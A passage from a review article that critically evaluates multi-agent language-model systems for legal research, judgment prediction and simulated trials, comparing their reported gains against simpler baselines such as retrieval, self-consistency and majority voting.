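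They also wrote the questions to depend on information from 2024 to 2026. The gain was largest, at 61.5 points, on tax, corporate and financial questions, many of which were about a threshold or deadline that had recently changed. It was smallest, at 12.5 points, on criminal, drug and state law, where GPT-4o-mini answered most questions correctly without search, probably because the answers had appeared in news coverage. The test is good evidence that search helps when a model lacks the relevant facts, but weak evidence of how much it would help on legal questions in general.

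Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on these questions from 58% to 30%. Yuan and Wang call the problem "confident confabulation", in which the model recalls an outdated figure and builds a plausible argument on it. They tested only one chain-of-thought prompt, and another might have lowered the score less. But a model can't work out a tax threshold that Congress changed after its training, however long it reasons.

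The later run, unlike the earlier one, also tested the model with search alone. Search raised the score from 84% to 90%, or three more correct answers, and the rest of L-MARS added one more. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points, so the intervals overlap heavily. Even the four-question lead of L-MARS over the model alone is weak evidence. If L-MARS correctly answered every question that the model did, a four-to-nothing split would still arise by chance about one time in eight.

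Search added less because the model alone did much better, presumably from already knowing more of the recent law. The gain from search will also shrink on any other fixed set of questions as newer models come out, but lawyers' questions change as the law does. So the 84% doesn't mean that lawyers can do without search, particularly for a rule that changed last month.

On the bar exam, L-MARS got four more of the 594 questions right with Serper and five fewer with Tavily. Both changes are well within the margin of error. Scores rose in some subjects and fell in others (up 6.5 points in evidence, down 4.3 in constitutional law), as chance would produce with about 90 questions per subject. Zheng and colleagues, who assembled the bar questions, had found a similarly small effect with conventional retrieval. Their best method raised GPT-4o-mini's score by half a point.

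Yuan and Wang conclude that bar questions test reasoning from general principles that the model already knows, so web results only add noise. That may be right, but the way their query agent works suggests another explanation. A bar question is usually a long story about invented people. If the tests used the published code, the search engine received that story unaltered, which makes a poor query. An agent that planned its search, first identifying the legal issue and then looking for the rule, might do better than plain RAG, but these results don't test that.

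The two mistakes that L-MARS made in the earlier run on recent law also suggest a use for agents. One question was about how the US selects applicants for H-1B work visas, and the other was about the date when stock trades had to start settling within one business day. In both cases the search found pages on the right topic but missed the sentence with the answer. A judge that detected the gap could have ordered another search. But more text does not always help. On a sample of 50 bar questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 66% with one search result and 62% with five or ten, a difference of two questions. Reading full pages instead of snippets took 40 times as long and left the score at 64%.

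### The citation audit

The clearest advantage of L-MARS over plain RAG is in its citations. Yuan and Wang measured them with a score called strict citation F1. An F1 score combines two shares, precision and recall. For citations, precision is usually the share of citations that support the claims they accompany, and recall is the share of all claims that have a supporting citation. The formula is

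F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The strict version gives no credit for partial support. Suppose an answer makes eight claims and cites one source for each of five. Two of the sources fully support their claims, one supports only half of its claim, one is about a different rule, and one link is dead. Precision is 2/5, or 0.40, and recall is 2/8, or 0.25, so the F1 score is 0.31. If four of the five sources fully supported their claims, the F1 score would be 0.62.

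L-MARS scored 0.25, nearly double plain RAG's 0.13 but still low. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.25 would mean that a quarter of the citations supported their claims and a quarter of the claims had support. A lawyer would have to check every citation in either system's answers.

Yuan and Wang used a Gemini model for the scoring and checked it against their annotator's judgements on 65 claims. The annotator did not know which system had made each claim or how Gemini had labelled it. A Claude agent opened the cited pages and pointed out possibly relevant passages, but the annotator made the decisions. The annotator and Gemini agreed only moderately on whether a citation supported its claim, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, below the minimum of 0.55 that Yuan and Wang had set in advance. On a finer three-way scale, kappa was 0.22.

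Many of the disagreements were about whether a page would open. In 15 cases Gemini reached a page that the annotator couldn't, and in 10 cases the reverse happened. Web pages are added and removed, and some sites block automated visitors, so an audit a few weeks later might give different scores to the same answers. Among the 35 claims that neither Gemini nor the annotator marked as unreachable, kappa rose to 0.52, still below the minimum.

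This noise affects both systems, so it makes the size of L-MARS's lead uncertain but doesn't cancel it. L-MARS may lead because its judge found better sources or because its summary agent had firmer instructions to cite them. A single model can follow the same instructions, so the next comparison should give plain RAG the same citation prompt.

### ChatLaw: four roles and a specially trained model

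ChatLaw is one of the best-known multi-agent legal systems, and much of its reputation comes from beating GPT-4. *Chatlaw* (Cui, Ning and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) describes a virtual law firm for people in China who can't afford a lawyer. In its example, a user seeks divorce advice. A legal assistant agent asks about the children, the couple's finances, their history and what each of them wants, and enters the answers in a structured record. A researcher agent uses that record to search for statutes and similar cases. A senior lawyer agent then gives advice, and an editor agent turns it into a report or legal document.

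The assistant is the most distinctive part of this design. People seeking advice often leave out a fact that would change the answer, and neither a better search nor a panel discussion can recover it. An agent could recover it by asking, as could a single model with the same checklist.

The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't test any of this. It uses a base model that Cui and colleagues trained on legal data drawn from a collection of about four million samples. The model has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each layer contains several small networks and sends each word fragment to two of them. These experts are not agents, because they don't have roles, hold a discussion or use tools.

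Cui and colleagues' model scored 60.08 on LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks, against 52.35 for GPT-4. InternLM2-7B, from the model family they built on, scored 43.78. The gap of about 16 points between their model and InternLM2-7B roughly estimates how much the legal training and the extra networks added.

Cui and colleagues report that ChatLaw's model averaged 115 on China's qualifying exam for lawyers from 2018 to 2022, compared with 104 for GPT-4. But GPT-4's yearly scores average 98.4, so one of the published figures must be wrong. They also describe their model's lead as consistent, although in 2022 it scored 78 and GPT-4 scored 118. Older exam questions in the training data could explain this pattern, but one bad year isn't enough to establish that they do.

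Cui and colleagues also compared the systems on real requests for legal advice. Graders scored the answers from 0 to 10 on six qualities, and ChatLaw did best overall, particularly on completeness, guidance and authority. One of the paper's authors provided the manual evaluation. Cui and colleagues say the results confirm the value of the multi-agent framework, but they don't compare it with the same trained model without the four roles. Even if the full system wrote these answers, it differed from GPT-4 in training as well as workflow.

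*From Query to Counsel* (2026) has the same problem. Its system breaks a request for advice into a graph of people, events, intentions and legal issues, which several agents then work through. The paper reports that the system beats both general and legal models on LawBench, but the system was also trained on the paper's own collection of consultations. The metrics measure similarity to a reference answer, and training on such answers raises the scores even without agents.

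### What newer research systems measure

Planning is more obviously useful for writing a whole research report than for answering multiple-choice questions. *LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes such reports on Chinese law, built on DeepSeek-V4. A planner agent splits a request into three to five smaller questions, and executor agents research them in parallel, searching 220,000 statutory provisions, 100,000 court cases, the web and the user's own documents. A final agent merges the findings into a report with clickable citations. The system ranks a national statute above a lower-ranking regulation, whereas an ordinary search would rank them mainly by how well the text matches the query.

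The evaluation measures search quality and user satisfaction, but not what the agents add. For 20 legal queries, two annotators with legal backgrounds judged the top five passages:

| Search method | Relevant passages in the top five | Ranking quality (nDCG, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| User's original query | 76% | 85.5 |
| Query rewritten by the model | 75% | 85.9 |
| Both queries combined | 79% | 90.9 |

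Searching with both queries found about three more relevant passages per hundred and ranked the results better. With only 20 queries, the increase in relevant passages found could easily be chance. Either way, a plain RAG system could rewrite its queries the same way without a planner or executors.

In the user study, participants rated the reports 4.4 out of 5 for value. Those with a legal background, who were best able to judge the sources, rated the evidence 3.8 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.5 from those without. Participants didn't try plain RAG or a single agent for comparison, so the ratings can't show whether the planner and executors made the reports better.

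Cheng and colleagues publish a shortened version of a report that the system generated when a user asked how much compensation a dismissed worker can claim. According to the report, the amount depends on the type of dismissal. Lawful dismissal with compensation usually brings years of service multiplied by monthly wage, and unlawful dismissal brings twice that. This is more helpful than a single figure. But for the only court case it cites, the shortened report gives the employer's argument that it owed nothing and omits the court's decision. The citation may be real and on the right topic, but it gives the worker little idea of who would win.

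*LegalGraphRAG* (2026) uses a more suitable baseline, comparing its workflow with other systems that retrieve from graphs of linked documents. In this workflow, a researcher agent retrieves evidence, an auditor checks it against the source documents and an adjudicator writes the conclusion. The paper reports that the workflow was more accurate than the other systems. Access to documents alone can't explain the gain, because those systems had it too. But the workflow also relies on a new way of organising legal sources, so the gain could come from a better index rather than the auditor.

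A study could separate these effects by comparing plain RAG, a single agent that can search repeatedly, and a team of agents, all using the same base model and documents. The single agent and the team would also need the same budget. None of the studies in this section reports results for all three systems.

### Where a multi-step search goes wrong

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced the mistakes 18 legal agents made on 3,414 questions about Chinese law and sorted them into 27 types, some about the law itself and others about the agent's process.

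| Step | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Planning | The agent settles on a criminal charge before reading all the facts, then cites only statutes that fit it |
| Calling a tool | It looks for court cases with a tool that searches only statutes |
| Reading the results | It receives five relevant statutes and reads only the first, or misreads a case from 2018 as one from 2008 |
| Remembering | It forgets a fact that the user confirmed earlier |
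| Citing the law | It cites Article 1300 of a code that has 1,260 articles |
| Applying the law | It states the test for good faith correctly, then applies it to someone who knew the truth |

Better retrieval can prevent an agent from inventing an article, but not from misreading a date or misapplying the right rule. Errors also tend to occur together. Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal appeared together 2.8 times as often as they would have if the two errors were unrelated.

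The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple search loop, made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts. That figure overstates how often such agents fail on ordinary questions, because Zhou and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question from their source collections only if six other models had each failed it in all four attempts. A language model also checked each answer for every type of error, and legal experts agreed with 86.9% of its decisions. Over so many checks, occasional false alarms add up. If each answer went through 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of flawless answers would appear to contain an error.

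Comparisons between agents are more useful because Zhou and colleagues ran five base models in three frameworks, all with the same 14 tools. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result. Plan-and-Execute adds a written plan at the start. LawThinker adds a separate stage that checks the search results, for example by looking up the exact text of a statute. The table gives the percentage of attempts with at least one error of each kind.

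| Base model | Legal errors: ReAct | Legal errors: Plan-and-Execute | Legal errors: LawThinker | Process errors: ReAct | Process errors: Plan-and-Execute | Process errors: LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 88.2 | 88.1 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.4 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 82.3 | 85.5 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
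| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.5 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 74.2 | 82.9 | 75.4 |

Neither the plan nor the checking stage did much to reduce errors about the law. For any one base model, the three frameworks' rates were within about 3 points of one another. LawThinker had a lower rate of process errors than ReAct only with GPT-5.4, by 14 points. With the other four models its rate was 1 to 12 points higher, although Zhou and colleagues write that it excels at preventing these errors. Written plans led to more process errors than ReAct with all five models. A step meant to catch mistakes can evidently introduce new ones if the base model carries it out badly.

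All of these agents used a single model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a team of agents with debating or judging roles might make fewer errors, at a higher cost. They didn't report how the base models performed without tools, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether searching reduced errors overall.

Among multiple-choice questions that the agents answered correctly, an average of 68% of the answers still contained an error about the law in the reasoning, and 37% contained a process error. False alarms inflate these rates too, but L-MARS also gave a correct answer with a faulty explanation. Asked about Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, L-MARS correctly chose the answer that President Trump had revoked it on January 20, 2025. But although its search results included official sources, its explanation said he had done so "during his final week in office",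 when it was actually the first day of his second term.

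## What do agents add to predicting judgments and arguing cases?

Courts decide cases after argument between opposing sides, and often after discussion among several judges, so a team of agents might suit this work better than it suits exam questions. Papers proposing such teams report predictions closer to real court decisions than those from a single prompt. But the main papers don't include self-consistency as a baseline, and in the one test that counted the effects of debate separately, debate alone made more correct predictions wrong than wrong predictions correct.

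### Predicting what a court decided

In legal judgment prediction, a system receives a description of the facts and predicts the court's decision. For criminal cases, *VERDICT* (2026) defines that decision as the article of law, the charge and the prison term. In civil cases, the system may predict only which side wins.

Jiang and Yang argue in *Agents on the Bench* (2024) that courts use panels of judges because considering several viewpoints reduces individual bias, and that agents can do the same. Chen, Mao and colleagues add in *Debate-Feedback* (2025) that predicting a judgment is more like finding a compromise between opposing views than working through a proof.

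### A bench of simulated judges

Jiang and Yang's system, also described in a journal version, *AgentsBench* (2025), imitates the mixed panels of lay and professional judges in Chinese courts. The same base model plays every judge, but the prompts tell professional judges to follow legal rules and lay judges to consider ethics and society. Each judge proposes a prison term with reasons. The presiding judge then summarises the disagreements and everyone reconsiders. They repeat this until the presiding judge finds a consensus or the panel reaches its limit on rounds.

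In the published example, an official took 28,900 yuan in bribes and defrauded a businessman of 300,000 yuan. The three judges first proposed 60, 48 and 54 months, then agreed on 54 in the second round. The real sentence was 58 months. Jiang and Yang attribute the close result to deliberation, but 54 was already the average of the first three proposals, and the presiding judge's initial proposal of 60 was closer to the real sentence.

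In the discussion, one judge also wrote that the defendant may have shown remorse and might be a first-time offender, then treated both as established in the next round. The case description mentions a confession but not remorse or a clean record. *LawThinker* (2026) criticises AgentsBench and similar systems for leaving such intermediate steps largely unverified.

Jiang and Yang tested the system on 500 Chinese criminal cases from the LawBench collection. The input included the charge and the relevant article of law, so the system had to predict only the prison term. The scores measure how close the prediction is to the real term, with 100 as a perfect match. The syllogism prompt has the model state the legal rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion.

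| Base model | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought | Syllogism prompt | AgentsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 74.2 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 86.3 |

AgentsBench led the best baseline by 4 to 5 points with all three models. It is hard to convert that lead into months. The published formula is

score = log(|predicted term − real term| + 1) / log(largest possible difference + 1)

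This formula gives 0 for a perfect prediction, so the reported scores are presumably 1 minus this value. If the largest possible difference is 300 months, a four-month miss would score 72, and an average of 86.3 would mean a typical miss of just over one month. That seems too accurate for GPT-4, so the scoring program probably used a different formula.

The baselines don't include self-consistency or a trained classifier. Jiang and Yang reply in the journal version that they know of no other multi-agent framework for the task and that their two reasoning prompts are the best existing methods for language models. But averaging several sampled answers is an obvious baseline for a numerical prediction, because the absolute error of the average is never larger than the average absolute error of the answers. In the bribery case, the three initial proposals missed by 2, 10 and 4 months, or 5.3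 on average, while the average of the proposals missed by 4.

Three legal professionals also reviewed the outputs for 100 cases. They judged that, with GPT-4 as the underlying model, 76.2% of AgentsBench's outputs took proper account of moral and social factors, compared with 52.2% for the syllogism prompt. This was a large gain, but AgentsBench explicitly tells its lay judges to discuss those factors. Although AgentsBench's sentences were closer to the court's, the reviewers rated them no more compliant with the law, at 56.5% against 56.8% for the syllogism prompt.

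### A debate before a judge

Chen and colleagues' system, Debate-Feedback, has a judge, several debaters and an assistant model. The judge makes an initial prediction. The debaters then give their opinions, read one another's and respond. The assistant, which Chen and colleagues trained on past cases and debates, rates the reliability of each argument, and the judge predicts again. Finally, a "smoothing" step blends the new prediction with the old one:

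blended prediction = (1 − T) × previous prediction + T × latest prediction

Chen and colleagues set T to 0.5. If the judge gave the plaintiff an 80% chance before the debate and 40% after it, the blended figure would be 60%, and the system would still predict a win for the plaintiff. They found that two to four debaters and two or three rounds usually worked well.

The system predicts whether the plaintiff or the defendant won in CaseLaw, a dataset of court cases, and which articles of law apply in CAIL18, a dataset of Chinese criminal cases. The published CaseLaw example is an American lawsuit from 1865 about a lost trunk. GPT-4o played the judge and the debaters.

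| Method | CaseLaw accuracy | CAIL18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN with BERT (trained classifier) | 58% | 39% |
| Legal-BERT (trained classifier) | 63% | 22% |
| Lawformer (trained classifier) | 53% | 38% |
| GPT-4o alone | 64% | 31% |
| Debate-Feedback without assistant | 66% | 42% |
| Debate-Feedback with assistant | 67% | 45% |

Chen and colleagues did include trained classifiers, and two of them beat GPT-4o alone on the Chinese cases (CAIL18). The full system led the best classifier by 4 points on CaseLaw and 6 on CAIL18. But no method did well on CAIL18. When every article of law counts equally, however rare, the full system's F1 score was only 0.16, and the best classifier's was 0.12.

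Self-consistency is missing here too, but Chen and colleagues did test few-shot prompting, chain-of-thought and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own attempts, on 12,000 CaseLaw cases and 3,000 from CAIL18. Debate-Feedback with the assistant beat Reflexion, the best of these, by 2.6 points on CaseLaw and 13.0 on CAIL18. Samples this large make chance an unlikely explanation, but Debate-Feedback may have had a stronger base model than the other methods. The paper gives GPT-4o mini as the model for this comparison, yet Debate-Feedback's scores are almost identical to those it got with GPT-4o.

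An appendix shows what the debate did to the judge's first answers on 3,000 CaseLaw cases:

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 102 | 115 | 62.8% |
| With smoothing | 93 | 11 | 65.7% |

Without smoothing, the judge's predictions were slightly worse with the debate than without it. Chen and colleagues explain that the debaters for the plaintiff and the defendant struggle to agree because legal predictions are partly subjective. They added the assistant and the smoothing step for this reason, and acknowledge that they did not study in depth how much each contributes. Smoothing averages several predictions by the same judge, much like self-consistency, so a plain vote over repeated predictions might give much of the CaseLaw gain. The larger gain on Chinese cases was not broken down by component.

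### Courtroom debate in other hands

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) tests Debate-Feedback with three small open models on a different task, deciding whether a defendant is guilty. The results varied widely. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the system convicted 43% of defendants whom South Korean courts had acquitted. With Llama-3.1-8B, it acquitted 56% of the guilty defendants in a set of Chinese cases. This doesn't refute the GPT-4o results, since small models may handle a debate badly, but it suggests that the method depends on its base model.

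In Jeong and Lee's own system, a defence lawyer agent challenges the judge at three points: whether the act was an offence, whether it was justified and whether the defendant was responsible for it. In one test, adding the lawyer cut wrongful convictions from 53.2% of innocent defendants to 10.7%, but raised wrongful acquittals from 3.9% of guilty defendants to 33.9%. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that makes verdicts fairer rather than sharper. A neutral critic did not have the same effect, so the defence role matters. But a single prompt with an instruction to acquit in case of reasonable doubt might also shift verdicts towards acquittal.

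In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026) used GPT-5-mini to test a debate between plaintiff, defendant and judge agents on yes-or-no questions. They sampled 250 questions from each of five collections, four of them legal. The average scores of the debate, two other multi-agent designs and a single model call were within 1.5 points of one another. When the courtroom debate and the single call disagreed, the debate was right 47% of the time. Steging and colleagues see promise in the cases that only the agents solved, but users would need a way to tell which answer to trust to benefit from them.

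### Writing arguments, and knowing when to stop

An agent that argues a case, unlike one that predicts the result, should make the best honest argument for its side. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) describes a system that writes a plaintiff's argument, a defendant's reply and a plaintiff's rebuttal in US trade secret disputes. After each draft, a Factor Analyst checks the facts and can stop the argument if it has no basis. An Argument Polisher then suggests improvements, and the model may revise the draft once.

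Each dispute is synthetic and consists of a current case and two precedents, described by short lists of standard facts such as "security measures" or "disclosure in a public forum". Zhang and Ashley generated 90 sets in which both sides had an argument, 90 in which the precedents had the wrong outcomes for the sides citing them, and 90 in which the current case shared no relevant facts with either precedent. In the last two groups, the correct response was to write nothing.

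In one of these disputes, GPT-4o mini with a single detailed prompt listed two facts as shared by the current case and the defendant's precedent, but neither was in the current case. The reflective system detected that the cases had nothing in common and stopped. The table gives the percentage of disputes in which each method correctly declined to argue.

| Base model | Precedents with wrong outcomes: detailed prompt | Precedents with wrong outcomes: reflective agents | No shared facts: detailed prompt | No shared facts: reflective agents |
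|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.1 | 92.2 | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.9 | 87.8 | 11.1 | 87.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2 | 92.2 | 0.0 | 42.2 |

The gains are very large for precedents with the wrong outcomes. They came from the review rather than the number of agents, since a debate without the two reviewers almost never stopped. The review didn't make the system overly cautious either. When an argument was possible, the reflective agents used 88.6% to 96.5% of the available facts, more than any baseline with the same model.

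Still, the task is artificially easy to check because the cases are reduced to lists of facts. A few lines of ordinary code could detect that two cases share no facts, but the GPT-4o agents missed this 87% of the time. Real cases are written in prose, and finding the relevant facts is much of a lawyer's work. GPT-4.1 extracted the facts from each argument for scoring, and no person judged whether the arguments were persuasive or legally sound. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge both limits and call human evaluation indispensable.

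### Simulating the whole trial

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SimCourt, which simulates a complete Chinese criminal trial. Agents play the judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer. They go through five stages, from preparation to the defendant's final statement, and can look up statutes and similar cases. The judge then decides on a prison term, probation and a fine.

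The prediction test used 200 cases, five for each of 40 common charges, with DeepSeek-V3 as the base model. PLJP retrieves and analyses similar cases without simulating a trial. *AgentCourt* (2024) describes lawyer agents that learn by arguing 1,000 simulated civil cases.

| Method | Prison term in the right legal range | Whether probation applies | Whether a fine applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 85.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% |
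| AgentCourt | 86.5% | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| PLJP | 82.5% | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| SimCourt without the trial | 87.0% | 50.5% | 68.0% |
| SimCourt | 88.0% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

The simulated trial barely affected prison terms, but it added 22.5 points on probation and 15.5 on fines. These gains are too large to be due to chance and are the best evidence so far that a simulated procedure can improve a judgment. A simpler method might also have worked. Without the trial, the judge scored 50.5% on probation, about what a coin toss would give on a yes-or-no question, so it may have needed only a prompt to consider probation separately. PLJP came within 4 points of SimCourt on probation without any trial. The comparison doesn't include self-consistency or a conventional classifier on its own.

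AgentCourt did little better than DeepSeek-V3 alone, though it was built for civil disputes. Its designers report that, on their own benchmark, the agents performed 12.1% better after their practice cases than before.

Three annotators who had passed China's national legal exam compared 20 trials simulated by SimCourt with records of real ones, without labels and in random order. Overall, they preferred the simulated judge in 19 cases and the simulated prosecutor and attorney in all 20. They may have been rewarding polished writing, since the real records were transcripts of speech and the agents wrote fluent prose with more citations. The simulated prosecutor did worst on lawful questioning, where the annotators preferred it in only 40% of cases, and in one trial it asked leading questions.

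### When the other people talk back

In *Ready Jurist One*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested models that must get their information through conversation. Their environment, J1-ENVS, has about 500 tasks from Chinese legal practice. Depending on the task, the model advises a member of the public, interviews a client to draft a complaint or a defence, or presides over a trial. GPT-4o plays the other people.

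Claude 3.7, the best of 17 models, averaged 62.3% on results and 50.2% on following procedure. GPT-4o answered 69.7% of yes-or-no questions correctly in general legal conversations, but 55.9% when it had to draw out the facts of a client's problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the highest score on the general yes-or-no questions, at 72.5%, but identified the right charge in only 1.4% of criminal trials, against 88.4% for Claude 3.7. Most failed trials ended without the required final result, so the problem was often running the hearing rather than knowing the law.

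J1-ENVS compares base models in the same roles, so it doesn't test whether a panel or a planner would do better. The failures suggest testing a workflow in which ordinary code tracks the stages and prevents a trial from ending without a judgment. Adding model calls could also reduce performance. *JurisBench*, which has models carry out four steps of a judge's work in sequence, reports marked drops in performance because early errors spread to later steps.

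Jia and colleagues scored some answers by exact match and had a model grade the rest, usually against a reference answer. The model's grades were close to human ones on average. But GPT-4o rated how consistently the simulated people behaved at about 94 out of 100, while human raters gave about 76. By contrast, in *LegalWorld* (2026), another simulated legal environment, 217 evaluators with legal backgrounds gave higher ratings than the model judge did.

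### Is a matching verdict a correct prediction?

The "facts" in these datasets usually come from documents that a court wrote after deciding the case. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, point out that litigants don't have such facts early in a case, when a prediction would be most useful. The text may also reveal the outcome. Chen and colleagues left out settlements and dismissals because the case texts state those outcomes. For SimCourt, DeepSeek-V3 extracted the indictment and evidence from the case documents and a legal expert helped refine them, but traces of the verdict could remain.

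Models may also have seen the judgments in training. The Chinese cases come from a public website, and Chen and colleagues' example prompt names the parties and the year. Zhang and colleagues kept the test cases out of SimCourt's case-search tool, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, but the base model may still have memorised them. Jia and colleagues used only documents from 2025 onwards, which is a better safeguard for the models they tested. Leakage makes the scores a poor guide to accuracy on new cases, but it doesn't by itself explain a gain from agents, because it helps the baseline too.

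Even without leakage, a prediction's score measures agreement with a court, not legal correctness. For the fraud in Jiang and Yang's example, Chinese law allows a sentence of three to ten years if the sum is "huge". Both 54 and 58 months are within that range, yet only 58 would get full marks. A system would also score well for reproducing a court's mistakes.

Most criminal judgments in these datasets are convictions, so a system can match the courts most of the time while treating nearly every defendant as guilty. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 real acquittals to test for this. An earlier model, trained partly on artificial acquittals, predicted convictions for 82.9% of these defendants. Jeong and Lee's system, which includes a defence-lawyer agent, did so for 16.7%. But a system that predicted acquittal for everyone would score perfectly on these cases, so this result has to be read alongside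 the rise in wrongful acquittals in their other test.

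## How much of the gain comes from extra computation?

When all the agents in a team use the same base model, extra computation probably accounts for most of the gain. A team calls its model many times per question, and a vote over many answers can raise accuracy even if no agent reads another's work. Few of the medical and legal papers compare their system with such a vote. Researchers who have done so, mostly on general questions, found that discussion between agents rarely adds much. The case for teams is stronger when they combine different companies' models, although the main medical study of such teams didn't equalise computation across the systems it compared.

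### Why voting helps without discussion

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and a program asks it five times. If the answers are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

A majority vote of five independent answers, each 70% likely to be right, is right about 84% of the time without any discussion. On multiple-choice questions, voting can help even when the model is right less than half the time, because the wrong votes split among several options. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, a vote of five with ties broken at random is right about 51% of the time. But if a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding voters makes the result worse.

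The gain depends on the answers having different errors. If all five answers are wrong on the same questions, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single answer. Real models fall between this case and fully independent errors. For example, a model might always get 60 of 100 questions right, always get 25 wrong, and get the other 15 right two times in three. It would score 70 on average with one answer per question, and only about 72 with a vote of five.

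On MedQA, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.3% with one chain-of-thought answer and 89.9% with a vote over several answers. If its errors were independent across attempts, a vote over five answers would have scored about 98%, so most of its mistakes must recur when it retries a question.

A workflow can benefit from repeated attempts in the same way. The five specialists in MedAgents give the model five chances to find the answer, and MAI-DxO's ensemble runs the whole panel several times. To test whether the discussion helps, researchers have to give a single model a similar number of attempts.

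### Does debate improve on a vote?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of debate. Five copies of a small open model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the researchers took a vote either immediately or after rounds of debate. In the three forms of debate they tested, agents read everyone's answers, read only some of them, or received a new answer from a central agent. The table gives average accuracy across the benchmarks.

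| Base model | One answer | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The best debates had two rounds after the first answers, so they took about 15 model calls per question, compared with five for the vote. Longer debates usually did worse. When Qwen agents could read every agent's answers, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

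With Qwen, the vote's lead over debate comes entirely from a test of plain arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate method with the best average across tests scored 76%. Without that test, the two are level at about 73%, while with Llama the vote still leads by 2 points. On professional medicine questions, Qwen did slightly better with debate (81.6% at best, against 79.4% for the vote), and Llama did slightly better with the vote (82.0% against 80.2%). Each difference is about five or six questions out of 272, so the medical results are best treated as a tie.

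Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks answers in proportion to the weights. It adds one to an answer's weight each time another agent gives that answer. An agent with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one is right 70% of the time. If it receives five answers from agents like itself, an average of 3.5 will be right and 1.5 wrong. Its weights become 10.5 and 4.5 on average, so the right answer still has 70% of the total. In this model, the agent's probability of being right is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value.

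Debate can make the final vote less accurate, because agents that have heard the same answers become more likely to make the same mistakes. With the weights above, a vote of five agents is right 83.7% of the time if they vote immediately and 82.6% of the time if they first hear one another's answers.

The theory assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. If agents found correct arguments more convincing than incorrect ones, debate would improve accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with Hu and colleagues' theorem on when debate beats a majority vote. One condition is that at least one agent offers an answer that strongly fits the underlying truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that agents can also gain on average if they give more weight to confident answers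 and more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

So the two theories are compatible, and the disagreement is about how real agents behave. In the audit of medical panels, agents usually restated an early view instead of going back to the evidence, so their discussion was closer to counting answers than to judging them.

### Five debate methods on nine benchmarks

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five published debate methods on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and adjusted the methods to make about six model calls per question.

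With GPT-4o mini, the debate methods beat a plain prompt in 34 of 45 comparisons, so their reported gains over plain prompting were mostly real. But across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, no debate method was significantly better than chain-of-thought prompting, which takes one call, in more than 20% of cases.

On MMLU, a broad academic exam, GPT-4o mini scored 65.3% with a plain prompt, 80.7% with chain-of-thought, 82.1% with self-consistency and 80.4% with the best debate method. Comparing debate only with the plain prompt would show a gain of 15 points. Self-consistency had the highest score on five of the seven benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues used it.

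There were exceptions on two benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a debate method called Exchange-of-Thought scored 75.9%, 2 points more than self-consistency. On the programming test HumanEval, AgentVerse scored 85.6%, compared with 78.1% for chain-of-thought. Programming suits teams of agents because one agent can check another's code, and a plain vote is awkward when correct programs rarely have the same text.

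Later evidence is also mostly unfavourable to teams. *PACE* (2026) pools comparisons with matched budgets. In one group of 18 comparisons on coding and computer tasks, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average, though each comparison used only 20 tasks. In the one positive exception, debate and mixture-of-agents scored 1.3 and 2.7 points above self-consistency, respectively. In mixture-of-agents, several model calls draft answers and a later call reads all the drafts before writing its own.

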